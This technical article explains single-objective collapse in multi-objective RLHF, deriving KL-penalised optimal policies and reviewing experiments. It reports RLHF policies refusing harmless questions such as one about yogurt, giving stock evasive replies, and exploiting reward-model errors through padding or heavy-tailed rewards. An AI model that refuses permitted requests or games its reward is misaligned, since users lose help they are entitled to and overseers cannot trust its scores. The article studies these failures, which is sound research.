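# Single-objective collapse in multi-objective RLHF: what language models produce when one reward has all the weight

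## Rewards, preference weights and corner policies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies from a language model, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Developers usually want several qualities at once, and these can conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness often do, since a refusal is usually harmless but seldom helpful. One approach is to score each quality separately and give each score a weight. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a model on the weighted sum.

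At the ends of the scale, one score has all the weight and the others have none. Some models trained or steered to such a setting strongly emphasize one quality but otherwise work normally. Others produce degenerate text, such as the same refusal to every question or long answers full of padding, and only this outcome is called single-objective collapse.

### From comparisons to a training objective

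The model that does the scoring is the reward model. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y). Its training data consist of prompts with two replies each, one that a person preferred (y_w) and one that the person rejected (y_l). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability of that preference at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training then minimises

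loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred, and two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two reward models may be on different scales.

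Next comes the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, give the standard objective in this form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the model it started from, and the average runs over prompts and the policy's own replies. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. If β is 0.2 and the policy has become a hundred times likelier than the starting model to give some reply, the logarithm is about 4.6, so that reply needs about 0.92 extra points of reward to offset the penalty. A small β lets the policy move far from the starting model to increase its reward.

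### Several rewards, one weighted sum

With several rewards, MORLHF replaces r(x, y) with w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … and keeps the rest of the objective unchanged. The preference weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The possible weightings form a line segment for two rewards and a triangle for three. At each corner, called a corner weight, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A model trained for a corner weight, or steered to it, is a corner policy. The KL penalty keeps its full strength at the corners. Giving helpfulness a weight of 0 therefore removes the helpfulness score from the sum, but the objective still penalizes any departure from the starting model, which may already have been fairly helpful.

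Corner weights make experiments easier to compare. An equal weighting of two rewards has different effects in different papers, because the reward with the wider range of scores dominates a raw sum and only some methods rescale the rewards first. At a corner, only one reward counts, and stretching its scale has the same effect as lowering β.

The table gives the average scores of four invented policies to illustrate what the weighted sum can and cannot distinguish. The example ignores the KL penalty, and each weighting lists harmlessness first.

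| Invented policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Sum at (1, 0) | Sum at (0.9, 0.1) | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Declines risky requests and offers a safe alternative | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers with warnings | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and strictly better on at least one. The policy that offers alternatives dominates the one that refuses everything. The other three policies in the table are undominated and make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. At the harmlessness corner the top two rows tie, so maximising the weighted sum does not favour the better one. A helpfulness weight of 0.1 separates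 them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) state in *Which Preferences to Train On?* the general rule that if every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the sum lies on the Pareto front, but if some weight is zero, it may be possible to improve the unweighted reward without lowering any other.

Nobody knows the true Pareto front except in invented examples. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that better data, a better algorithm or better settings could always push the front outwards, so a measured front shows only what a particular training procedure achieved.

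### Four ways to make a model follow the weights

The direct method is to retrain the model for each weighting. Its corner policies are ordinary single-reward RLHF models, so they are the clearest evidence of what a model produces when one reward has all the weight. Most papers try only a few weightings because retraining takes so much compute. Yang and colleagues used 1,477 GPU hours to train Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on five weightings of two rewards.

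Another family of methods merges parameters, which uses less compute than retraining. Developers train one model per reward from a common starting point, then average the models' parameters in proportion to the weights, as in rewarded soups. At a corner, the average is just one of the trained models, so merging and retraining give the same corner policies. This is not quite true of some variants. LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras (2026) present in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, trains one small set of add-on parameters (an adapter) per reward and mixes the adapters during and after training. Only one adapter is active at a corner, but it has also learned from replies to which both adapters contributed.

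Other methods state the preference in the prompt and train a single model to follow it. Lee and colleagues put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores there instead, and it converts a weight of 0 into a request for the lowest score in the training data, which is stronger than ignoring that reward. A corner policy in this family is the same network with a different prompt, and the prompt may have little effect. When Karouzos and Aletras moved the preference weights for a prompt-conditioned Qwen3.5-9B from one extreme to the other, its mean helpfulness score varied by only 0.30 points, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix on the same base model. If a model like that shows no collapse at the corner, the prompt may have failed to make it strongly favor one reward.

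The last family of methods applies the weights while the model generates text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes alignment at this stage as modifying the logits. *MATO* (2026), for example, models each preference separately and combines the logits according to the target weights. Other methods run several single-reward models and mix their predictions, or use reward models to guide one frozen model. When a method mixes single-reward models, a corner weight again means that only one of them determines the output.

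### Two test beds

Much of the direct evidence comes from two collections of prompts, each with its own reward models.

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022. Yang and colleagues describe it as 160,000 prompts with responses and human preference annotations. They use open models to score replies for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The harmlessness and helpfulness models are versions of GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, trained on the corresponding parts of HH-RLHF. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) varies the preference weights on the same dataset and reports that replies grow more detailed as the helpfulness weight rises.

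The two HH-RLHF reward models disagree far more than two unrelated scorers would. Lee and colleagues compared how the two models ranked pairs of replies from a language model that had not been optimised for either reward. The rankings matched for 26% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, and the rank correlation between the scores was −0.65. Training a policy to raise one score will therefore tend to lower the other, so a poor helpfulness score at the harmlessness corner is expected and is not by itself evidence of collapse.

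The other test bed, PKU-SafeRLHF, comes from Peking University, as do the Beaver reward and cost models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how such models are trained. Annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank two answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Beaver reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the loss given above. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fix its scale so that a cost above zero means harmful. Researchers who need a harmlessness reward flip the sign of the cost. Dai and colleagues were already wary of the harmlessness corner, warning that a model that refuses to answer can count as safe without being helpful, and that training should avoid over-optimising for harmlessness.

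The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of scorer. Lee and colleagues found that policies with most of the weight on harmlessness refused harmless HH-RLHF questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. They did not see this problem on BeaverTails, another Peking University dataset, whose prompts are harmful enough that refusing is the right response. A model that refuses everything would look well behaved on such prompts, so testing for this problem requires harmless questions.

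### Three signs of collapse

The literature has no settled test for collapse. Lee and colleagues, for instance, also use the word for a front that shrinks to a single point, which is a failure to respond to the weights and can happen to a model whose replies are perfectly good. The working criterion of this reference consists of three signs:

1. The output hardly depends on the prompt.
2. The output lacks the quality that its own reward stands for.
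3. Another policy does at least as well on the favoured reward and better on the other.

Yang and colleagues found that corner policies, which are trained on a single reward, tend to excel at that reward and lag on the others. If a policy shows no signs of collapse, this pattern is only specialisation, however far it lags.

Testing whether a model's output depends on the prompt requires replies to many prompts, but papers usually print only one or two. Lee and colleagues show a Llama 2 7B model answering a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." This reply doesn't mention hunting and could follow any question, but we can't tell from one example whether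 the model gives it to other prompts.

The reward model used in training gave the yogurt refusals positive scores, while a separate harmlessness model that was not used in training gave them negative scores. This looks like over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. However, the independent scorer is also a learned proxy, and a refusal to discuss yogurt does little harm. If harmlessness means only the absence of harm, the refusals are fully harmless, and the problem is a definition that an empty reply can satisfy. The evidence is stronger when people can read the replies and judge for themselves.

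Dominance by another policy is the easiest sign to measure and to over-interpret. Karouzos and Aletras trained ten versions of Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using two algorithms with five weightings each, including both corners. LambdaMix at equal weights beat all ten on both scores, so every corner policy technically shows the sign. But the helpfulness scores for each algorithm's five versions differed by no more than 0.80 points, which suggests that the weights changed these models only slightly and that LambdaMix was the more effective way to train. Dominance by a policy from the same training procedure is much better evidence that the corner weight itself is the cause.

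Karouzos and Aletras also print a case that looks like plain specialisation. They asked their LambdaMix model about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined, said that such practices can harm consumers and offered ethical marketing strategies instead. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained price anchoring and kept an ethical caveat. Both replies address the question, and each has the highest score of the three printed replies on its own reward (10.6 for harmlessness, 8.0 for helpfulness). The equal-weight reply scored lower than the helpfulness corner's reply on both helpfulness (5.7 against 8.0) and harmlessness (5.8 against 7.8). Yet the model's average harmlessness over the test prompts never fell as the weight on harmlessness rose. A single reply can easily dominate another by accident, so the third sign should be judged on averages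 over many prompts.

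## What the mathematics predicts when one reward has all the weight

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, a short formula for the probability of each reply once training has fully optimised the objective. With all the weight on one reward, the formula predicts collapse only under certain conditions. Another reward falls when the starting model's replies that score higher on the first tend to score lower on the second, and a weak KL penalty can let that drop grow until one or two replies have nearly all the probability. Other theorems cover ties between policies, qualities that an objective leaves out, and errors in the reward model. All these results rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

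### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and write R(y) for the weighted sum of rewards w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y). The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since R(y) equals β log e^(R(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into β log( π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / π(y) ). Now define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β),

so that the probabilities π\*(y) add up to 1. Substituting gives

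J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are the same, so π\* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026) proves this in a similar way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and traces the formula's history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning derived versions of it well before people fine-tuned language models. The last line also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π\*), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states in its own notation.

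In words, the optimal policy takes each reply's starting probability, multiplies it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and rescales. For any two replies a and b,

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

A half-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of a reply by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also warn that maximising reward without the penalty always turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), the optimum approaches the starting model as the penalty grows without bound, and as the penalty approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring replies that the starting model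 could produce.

At a corner, R(y) is just r₁(y), and r₂ disappears from the formula. According to *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards is the rescaled product of the optima for the separate rewards, each raised to the power of its weight. A weight of 0 turns r₂'s factor into 1, so only the optimum for r₁ remains. But the starting probabilities π₀ stay in the formula at every weighting, so some of the starting model's helpfulness can survive.

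### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is safe to answer but involves poison, and the starting model has four possible answers. The full answer lists the combinations and explains why they are dangerous. The padded answer gives the same list inside several paragraphs on kitchen hygiene. The hedged answer advises the user to read the labels and never mix products. The refusal declines to discuss the subject. All the numbers in this example are invented.

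| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Padded | 2.3 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Hedged | 1 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Refusal | −2 | 1 | 10% |

When harmlessness is the only reward and β is 0.1, the refusal gets 0.1 × e^10, about 2,203, and the hedged answer gets 0.2 × e^9, about 1,621. The full answer gets 74 and the padded one 11. The total is about 3,908, so the optimal policy refuses 56% of the time. The next table shows the same calculation for other settings.

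| | Harmlessness alone, β = 1 | Harmlessness alone, β = 0.1 | Harmlessness 0.9, helpfulness 0.1, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness alone, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.7% | 1.9% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Padded | 15.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| Hedged | 26.1% | 41.5% | 77.7% | under 0.1% |
| Refusal | 14.4% | 56.4% | 4.8% | under 0.1% |
| Mean helpfulness | 1.21 | −0.67 | 1.04 | 2.27 |
| Mean harmlessness | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

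The first two columns have the same corner weight and differ only in β. With the stronger penalty, the policy still resembles the starting model, which scored 1.46 for helpfulness and 0.61 for harmlessness. With the weaker penalty, the policy almost never gives informative answers. Two papers that report results "at the harmlessness corner" may therefore describe very different policies if they used different values of β or reward models with different scales.

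The starting model matters about as much. Suppose it refused this question 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, with the other three answers in the same proportions as before. At the same corner, with β still 0.1, the refusal's share falls from 56% to about 1%, and the hedged answer's share rises to 94%. A model that already tends to refuse is therefore much more likely to collapse in this way than one that has never learned to refuse.

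At the helpfulness corner, the padded answer wins because it scores 0.3 points higher than the full answer, which multiplies its odds against that answer by 20 when β is 0.1. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the padded answer is really more helpful. Suppose the padding makes the answer worse, so that its true helpfulness is 1.7, while the other three scores are accurate. True helpfulness then averages 1.34 in the starting model, 1.81 at the helpfulness corner with β at 1, and 1.73 with β at 0.1. The reward model's average score rises from 1.46 to 2.00 to 2.27. This is a small example of over-optimisation. Moderate training mostly removes refusals and hedges, which are less helpful, and further training mostly exploits the reward model's error about padding.

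### How the unweighted reward moves

There is a simple rule for what happens to the reward that has no weight. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the formula for π\* at a corner gives

dπ\*(y)/dλ = π\*(y) ( r₁(y) − E[r₁] ).

Replies that score above the current average gain probability and replies that score below it lose probability. Multiplying by r₂(y) and summing over replies gives the rule:

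dE[r₂]/dλ = Cov(r₁, r₂).

As 1/β increases, the mean of the unweighted reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards. Suppose a model is trained on harmlessness alone. If better harmlessness scores tend to go with worse helpfulness scores, the covariance is negative and helpfulness falls. If the two scores tend to rise together, the training also makes the model more helpful. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule with a different quantity in place of the second reward.

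In the cleaning-products example, the covariance under the starting model is −0.23. The rule therefore predicts that mean helpfulness will drop by about 0.23 as λ goes from 0 to 1, and the drop in the table is 0.25. The two differ slightly because the rule uses the covariance under the current policy, which changes as λ increases. At β = 0.1, the covariance has shrunk to −0.10 because nearly all the replies are refusals or hedges. Covariance is symmetric, so training for helpfulness alone initially lowers harmlessness just as fast.

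Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the total change from the starting model instead of the rate. For any measurable behaviour g, the change in its mean is

Cov₀( g, e^(λr₁) ) / Z,

where the subscript means that the covariance runs over the starting model's replies. Their interest is in sycophancy, but g can equally be helpfulness, length, or a variable that is 1 for refusals and 0 for everything else. For such a yes-or-no behaviour with starting probability p, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), multiplied by the difference between the average of e^(λr₁) among replies that show the behaviour and the average among those that don't. A behaviour that the starting model hardly ever shows has little room to grow unless the reward gap is large compared with β.

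The direction of the change can also reverse as the penalty weakens. Exponentials give most of the weight to extreme scores, and Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare replies with very high rewards can cause this reversal. In the example, training on harmlessness first raises the probability of the hedged answer from 20% to a peak of about 46% near β = 0.15. The probability then falls towards zero as β decreases further, because the refusal scores slightly higher. A covariance measured on the starting model therefore predicts the change reliably when the penalty is strong, but much less reliably when it is weak.

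These results give the conditions for collapse at a corner. A strongly negative covariance can do serious damage under a moderate penalty. A weak enough penalty can do the same even where the covariance starts out positive, because the policy ends up with whichever reply scores highest, and that reply may be a poor one. When the covariance is mild and the penalty is strong, a corner weight merely shifts the emphasis. Lee and colleagues measured strong disagreement between the two HH-RLHF reward models, which suggests that strongly negative covariance is common on that test bed. But the covariance rule alone doesn't distinguish specialisation from collapse. A one-point fall in mean helpfulness could mean that the policy answers every question more cautiously or that it has begun to give the same refusal to half of them.

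The rule also implies that an accurate harmlessness reward should cause no refusals on plainly harmless questions, however small β is. If every reasonable reply to a question about yogurt gets the same harmlessness score, the reward has no spread on that prompt. The covariance is then zero, because it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the optimal policy leaves the starting model's replies unchanged. Refusals of the kind that Lee and colleagues found must therefore occur either because the reward model scores a refusal above an ordinary answer even on harmless questions, or because habits that the model learned on dangerous prompts have spread to safe ones.

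### From the optimum to a trained model

The formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can't set the probability of refusing one question independently of all others. Shapira and colleagues present the formula as an idealisation that standard algorithms approximate when run close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model.

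Training may also stop well short of the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a policy's replies to a prompt differ little in penalised reward, the gradient is small, and the policy learns slowly on that prompt even when a much better policy exists. Reinforcement learning also raises the probability of replies that the model samples, and a refusal that turns up once in 100,000 attempts may never be sampled during training. In both cases the trained model will be closer to the starting model than the formula predicts, and a corner weight will look safer than it is.

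The error can also go the other way. In the example, the optimal policy at the harmlessness corner with β at 0.1 refuses 56% of the time. A policy that always refuses falls short of the optimum by only β log(1/0.564), or 0.057 points, while the starting model falls short by 0.217. The objective is so flat between the optimal mixture and total refusal that a training run could drift into total refusal and score almost as well. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of change and comparing settings than for predicting exact percentages.

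### Ties and near-ties

Lee and colleagues' rule about positive weights is part of an older theorem of multi-objective optimisation that also covers weights of zero. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better on every reward, which is a lower standard than ordinary Pareto optimality. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) restates the result from Miettinen's textbook that non-negative weights guarantee weak Pareto optimality and positive weights guarantee ordinary Pareto optimality.

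If a policy maximizes the weighted sum of rewards, no other policy can be strictly better on every reward, because at least one weight is positive and the other policy's sum would be higher. Another policy can be better on one reward and no worse on the others only if the reward it improves has zero weight. At a corner, where one reward has all the weight, improving any other reward adds nothing to the sum, so blanket refusal can tie with a more helpful policy when helpfulness has no weight.

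The KL penalty changes this, because the penalised objective has only one optimum. Two replies with equal harmlessness scores keep the odds they had in the starting model. If a refusal was twice as likely as a safe alternative with the same score, it stays twice as likely at every β. Training on harmlessness alone therefore favours neither reply, even if one is better. If helpfulness instead has a weight of 0.1 and the alternative is 3 points more helpful, then with β at 0.1 the odds shift towards the alternative by a factor of e^3, about 20. The alternative becomes about ten times as likely as the refusal.

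Exact ties are rare with learned scores, but near-ties have much the same effect. In the cleaning-products example, the refusal scores 0.1 points higher than the hedged answer on harmlessness and 3 points lower on helpfulness. A helpfulness weight of 0.01 makes the two equally likely. Compared with giving harmlessness all the weight, this raises mean helpfulness by about 0.25 and lowers mean harmlessness by about 0.01.

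This favourable trade-off is general because the corner policy maximises harmlessness minus the KL penalty, and small changes near a maximum barely lower the quantity being maximised. Adding a tiny helpfulness weight therefore lowers that quantity only in proportion to the square of the weight, while helpfulness rises in proportion to the weight itself. The gain may be too small to notice if β is large or if the policy's replies hardly differ in helpfulness. Even so, this result is the best theoretical argument for giving every reward a minimum weight.

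The theorem has a partial converse. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper about engineering design, states that if the set of achievable scores, together with everything worse, is convex, then every weakly optimal solution maximises some weighted sum. If the set isn't convex, no choice of weights can reach some parts of the front. With no limits on the policy, the set is always convex, because a policy that flips a coin between two others achieves the average of their scores. For a network with a fixed number of parameters, the set may not be convex. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the relation between a language model's parameters and its scores is highly non-convex, so it adjusts the reward weights during training.

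According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums find only the solutions at the two ends of a fully concave front. A model trained with equal weights could then behave much like a corner policy, and a small shift in the weights could flip it from one end to the other. The theory doesn't determine whether the fronts of real language models have this shape, so it has to be measured.

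### Qualities that the objective leaves out

A corner weight amounts to an objective that ignores some of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study such objectives in a model that doesn't involve language. The state of the world consists of L attributes, such as advertising revenue or the well-being of a community. A person's utility increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so not all attributes can be high together, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

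Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Splitting the resources evenly gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The proxy is then highest when those two are about 7.1 and the other two are zero, so optimising it from the even split lowers total utility from 20 to about 14.1.

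The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. If the feasible states above any given utility level always form a closed and bounded set, and some attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any proxy that omits this attribute eventually pushes utility to or below any chosen level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses and some technical requirements are met. Early trades between attributes may still be worthwhile under these conditions, and in the recommendation example utility rises before it falls.

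If helpfulness is the unmentioned attribute, the first theorem predicts that training for harmlessness alone will drive helpfulness to its lowest possible value. In the cleaning-products example that value is −2, the score of the refusal, and the optimal policy's mean helpfulness approaches it as β goes to zero. But mean helpfulness is still −0.67 at β = 0.1 and 1.21 at β = 1, because the KL term penalizes every departure from the starting model and the theorem assumes no such penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a suitable proxy yields real gains if the robot must keep all the unmentioned attributes constant. The KL penalty is a rough version of that restriction, since it limits how much the replies change overall but doesn't protect any particular quality.

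The assumption about resources is also doubtful for text. In the model, giving up some of an unmentioned attribute always allows more of a mentioned one. But a reply that declines a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative may be as harmless as a bare refusal. Removing the alternative would then gain nothing, so helpfulness would not have to fall to its minimum. The theorem applies best where more of one quality means less of the other, as with detail and caution when a user asks about dangerous chemicals.

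A third difference is that any positive weight on helpfulness takes the problem outside the theorem, because the objective then includes every attribute. Another option is to replace zero weights with thresholds. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one reward while keeping the others above set levels.

### Errors in the reward that remains

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy correctly measures the attributes it includes. But reward models also make errors, and at a corner no second reward can offset them. The main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the effect of these errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when the penalty succeeds. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true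 utility of a reply and X is the reward model's error.

The prediction depends on how often the reward has extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for a heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. They construct this policy by raising the combined probability of all replies that score above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

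A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Moving a fraction α of the policy's output to replies with starting probability q adds a KL divergence of roughly α log(α/q). If some faulty replies score 1,000 and the policy produces them once in 1,000 attempts, they add about 1 point to the average reward. If the starting model produced them once in 100,000 attempts, the KL divergence is about 0.005. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that extra point is less than a thousandth of a point. If the starting probability of a score instead shrinks like e^(−score), the same replies start with a probability of e^(−1000), and the KL divergence is about 1. In this second case, the penalty rises with the score because higher scores are so much rarer.

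When true utility is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy can gain an enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart". The closed-form optimum does not apply in this case, because Dymetman's proof requires the average of e^(r/β) under the starting model to be finite. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

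Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's expected utility grow without bound. Under those assumptions, optimising hard for a single flawed reward would not harm the quality it measures.

They tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, another 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama 7B chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise KL divergence by more than 13 units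 and reward by less than 0.03 points. Newer or larger reward models could behave differently, since both models are small and date from before mid-2024, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy tails, because a model with a limited context can score only finitely many texts. Developers can also bound the reward. Kwa and colleagues add that the catastrophic policies are only one family among many with high rewards, and that actual training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. The problem is not limited to cases where one reward has all the weight. A heavy-tailed reward still has a heavy tail when its weight is halved, and a second reward helps only if it gives very low scores to the same faulty replies.

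Real reward models most clearly break the assumption of independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true utility, but only mediocre replies have any error at all. The highest scores then go to mediocre replies with large positive errors, and selecting for a high enough reward brings the average utility back to that of the starting model, even without heavy-tailed errors. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under continued optimisation in their 2023 experiments with small reward models. Padding would fit the pattern if scorers overrate long answers most when those answers add little.

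## Experiments that train for harmlessness alone

Few experiments give harmlessness all the weight and then count refusals on harmless questions. The best-documented failures come from two Anthropic papers of 2022, but the policies in both learned from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so they are evidence about giving harmlessness most of the weight rather than all of it. Some runs from 2025 and 2026 come closer to training for harmlessness alone, and their results are less uniform. In one study, a very small model trained only on safety feedback lost a third of its helpfulness, while larger models became more helpful on ordinary requests.

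### Anthropic's overcautious assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that early in their project many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, for example, the policies recommended therapy or professional help. This fits the first sign of collapse, at least within sensitive topics, but they give no counts of the behaviour.

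"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" concludes that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The evidence comes from a policy with 52 billion parameters. During training, a reward model scored its replies to ordinary requests for help and to red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful output. On the red-teaming prompts, its scores rose to the upper tail of the reward model's scores for the human comparison data. On the requests for help, its scores stayed within the usual range and could probably have gone higher.

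Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. Bai and colleagues think that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to use it. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy. Its coefficient, β in the earlier formulas, was 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.1 points means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply only 52.5% of the time.

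The labels made the problem worse. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. When asking for help, they picked the better reply, but when red-teaming, they picked the more harmful one, because Anthropic wanted to explore how badly its models could behave. Red-teaming conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and beyond the first turn the data contained no sophisticated replies to harmful requests. The models could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what a good answer would be. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. More data of the same kind would not have produced one. If refusing counts as the least harmful behaviour, models can easily learn to refuse, and it is hard for them to improve on that.

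These comparisons became part of HH-RLHF, so the yogurt refusals that Lee and colleagues found may partly reflect the way the crowdworkers chose.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers choose the best reply. None of the overcautious policies had a helpfulness weight of zero, so they show that this failure can begin before harmlessness has all the weight, but not how much worse it would have been at that point.

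They did train a reward model on harmlessness data alone. It was one of a series, each trained on 42,000 comparisons, with mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. This model did far worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, which means that for most pairs of replies to ordinary requests, it gave the less helpful reply the higher score. A policy trained on such a reward could become unhelpful on safe questions even if habits learned from dangerous ones didn't carry over.

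Larger reward models were more robust to the mixture. Their accuracy rose steeply with the first small share of the missing data and then levelled off. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

### Fewer evasions and new stock phrases

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions. Once a user had asked something objectionable, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasiveness.

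Their new method replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. The model compared each pair of replies using one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, so the reward model was again trained on a mixture, with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting policy as "virtually never evasive" and say it gave nuanced answers to most red-teaming prompts.

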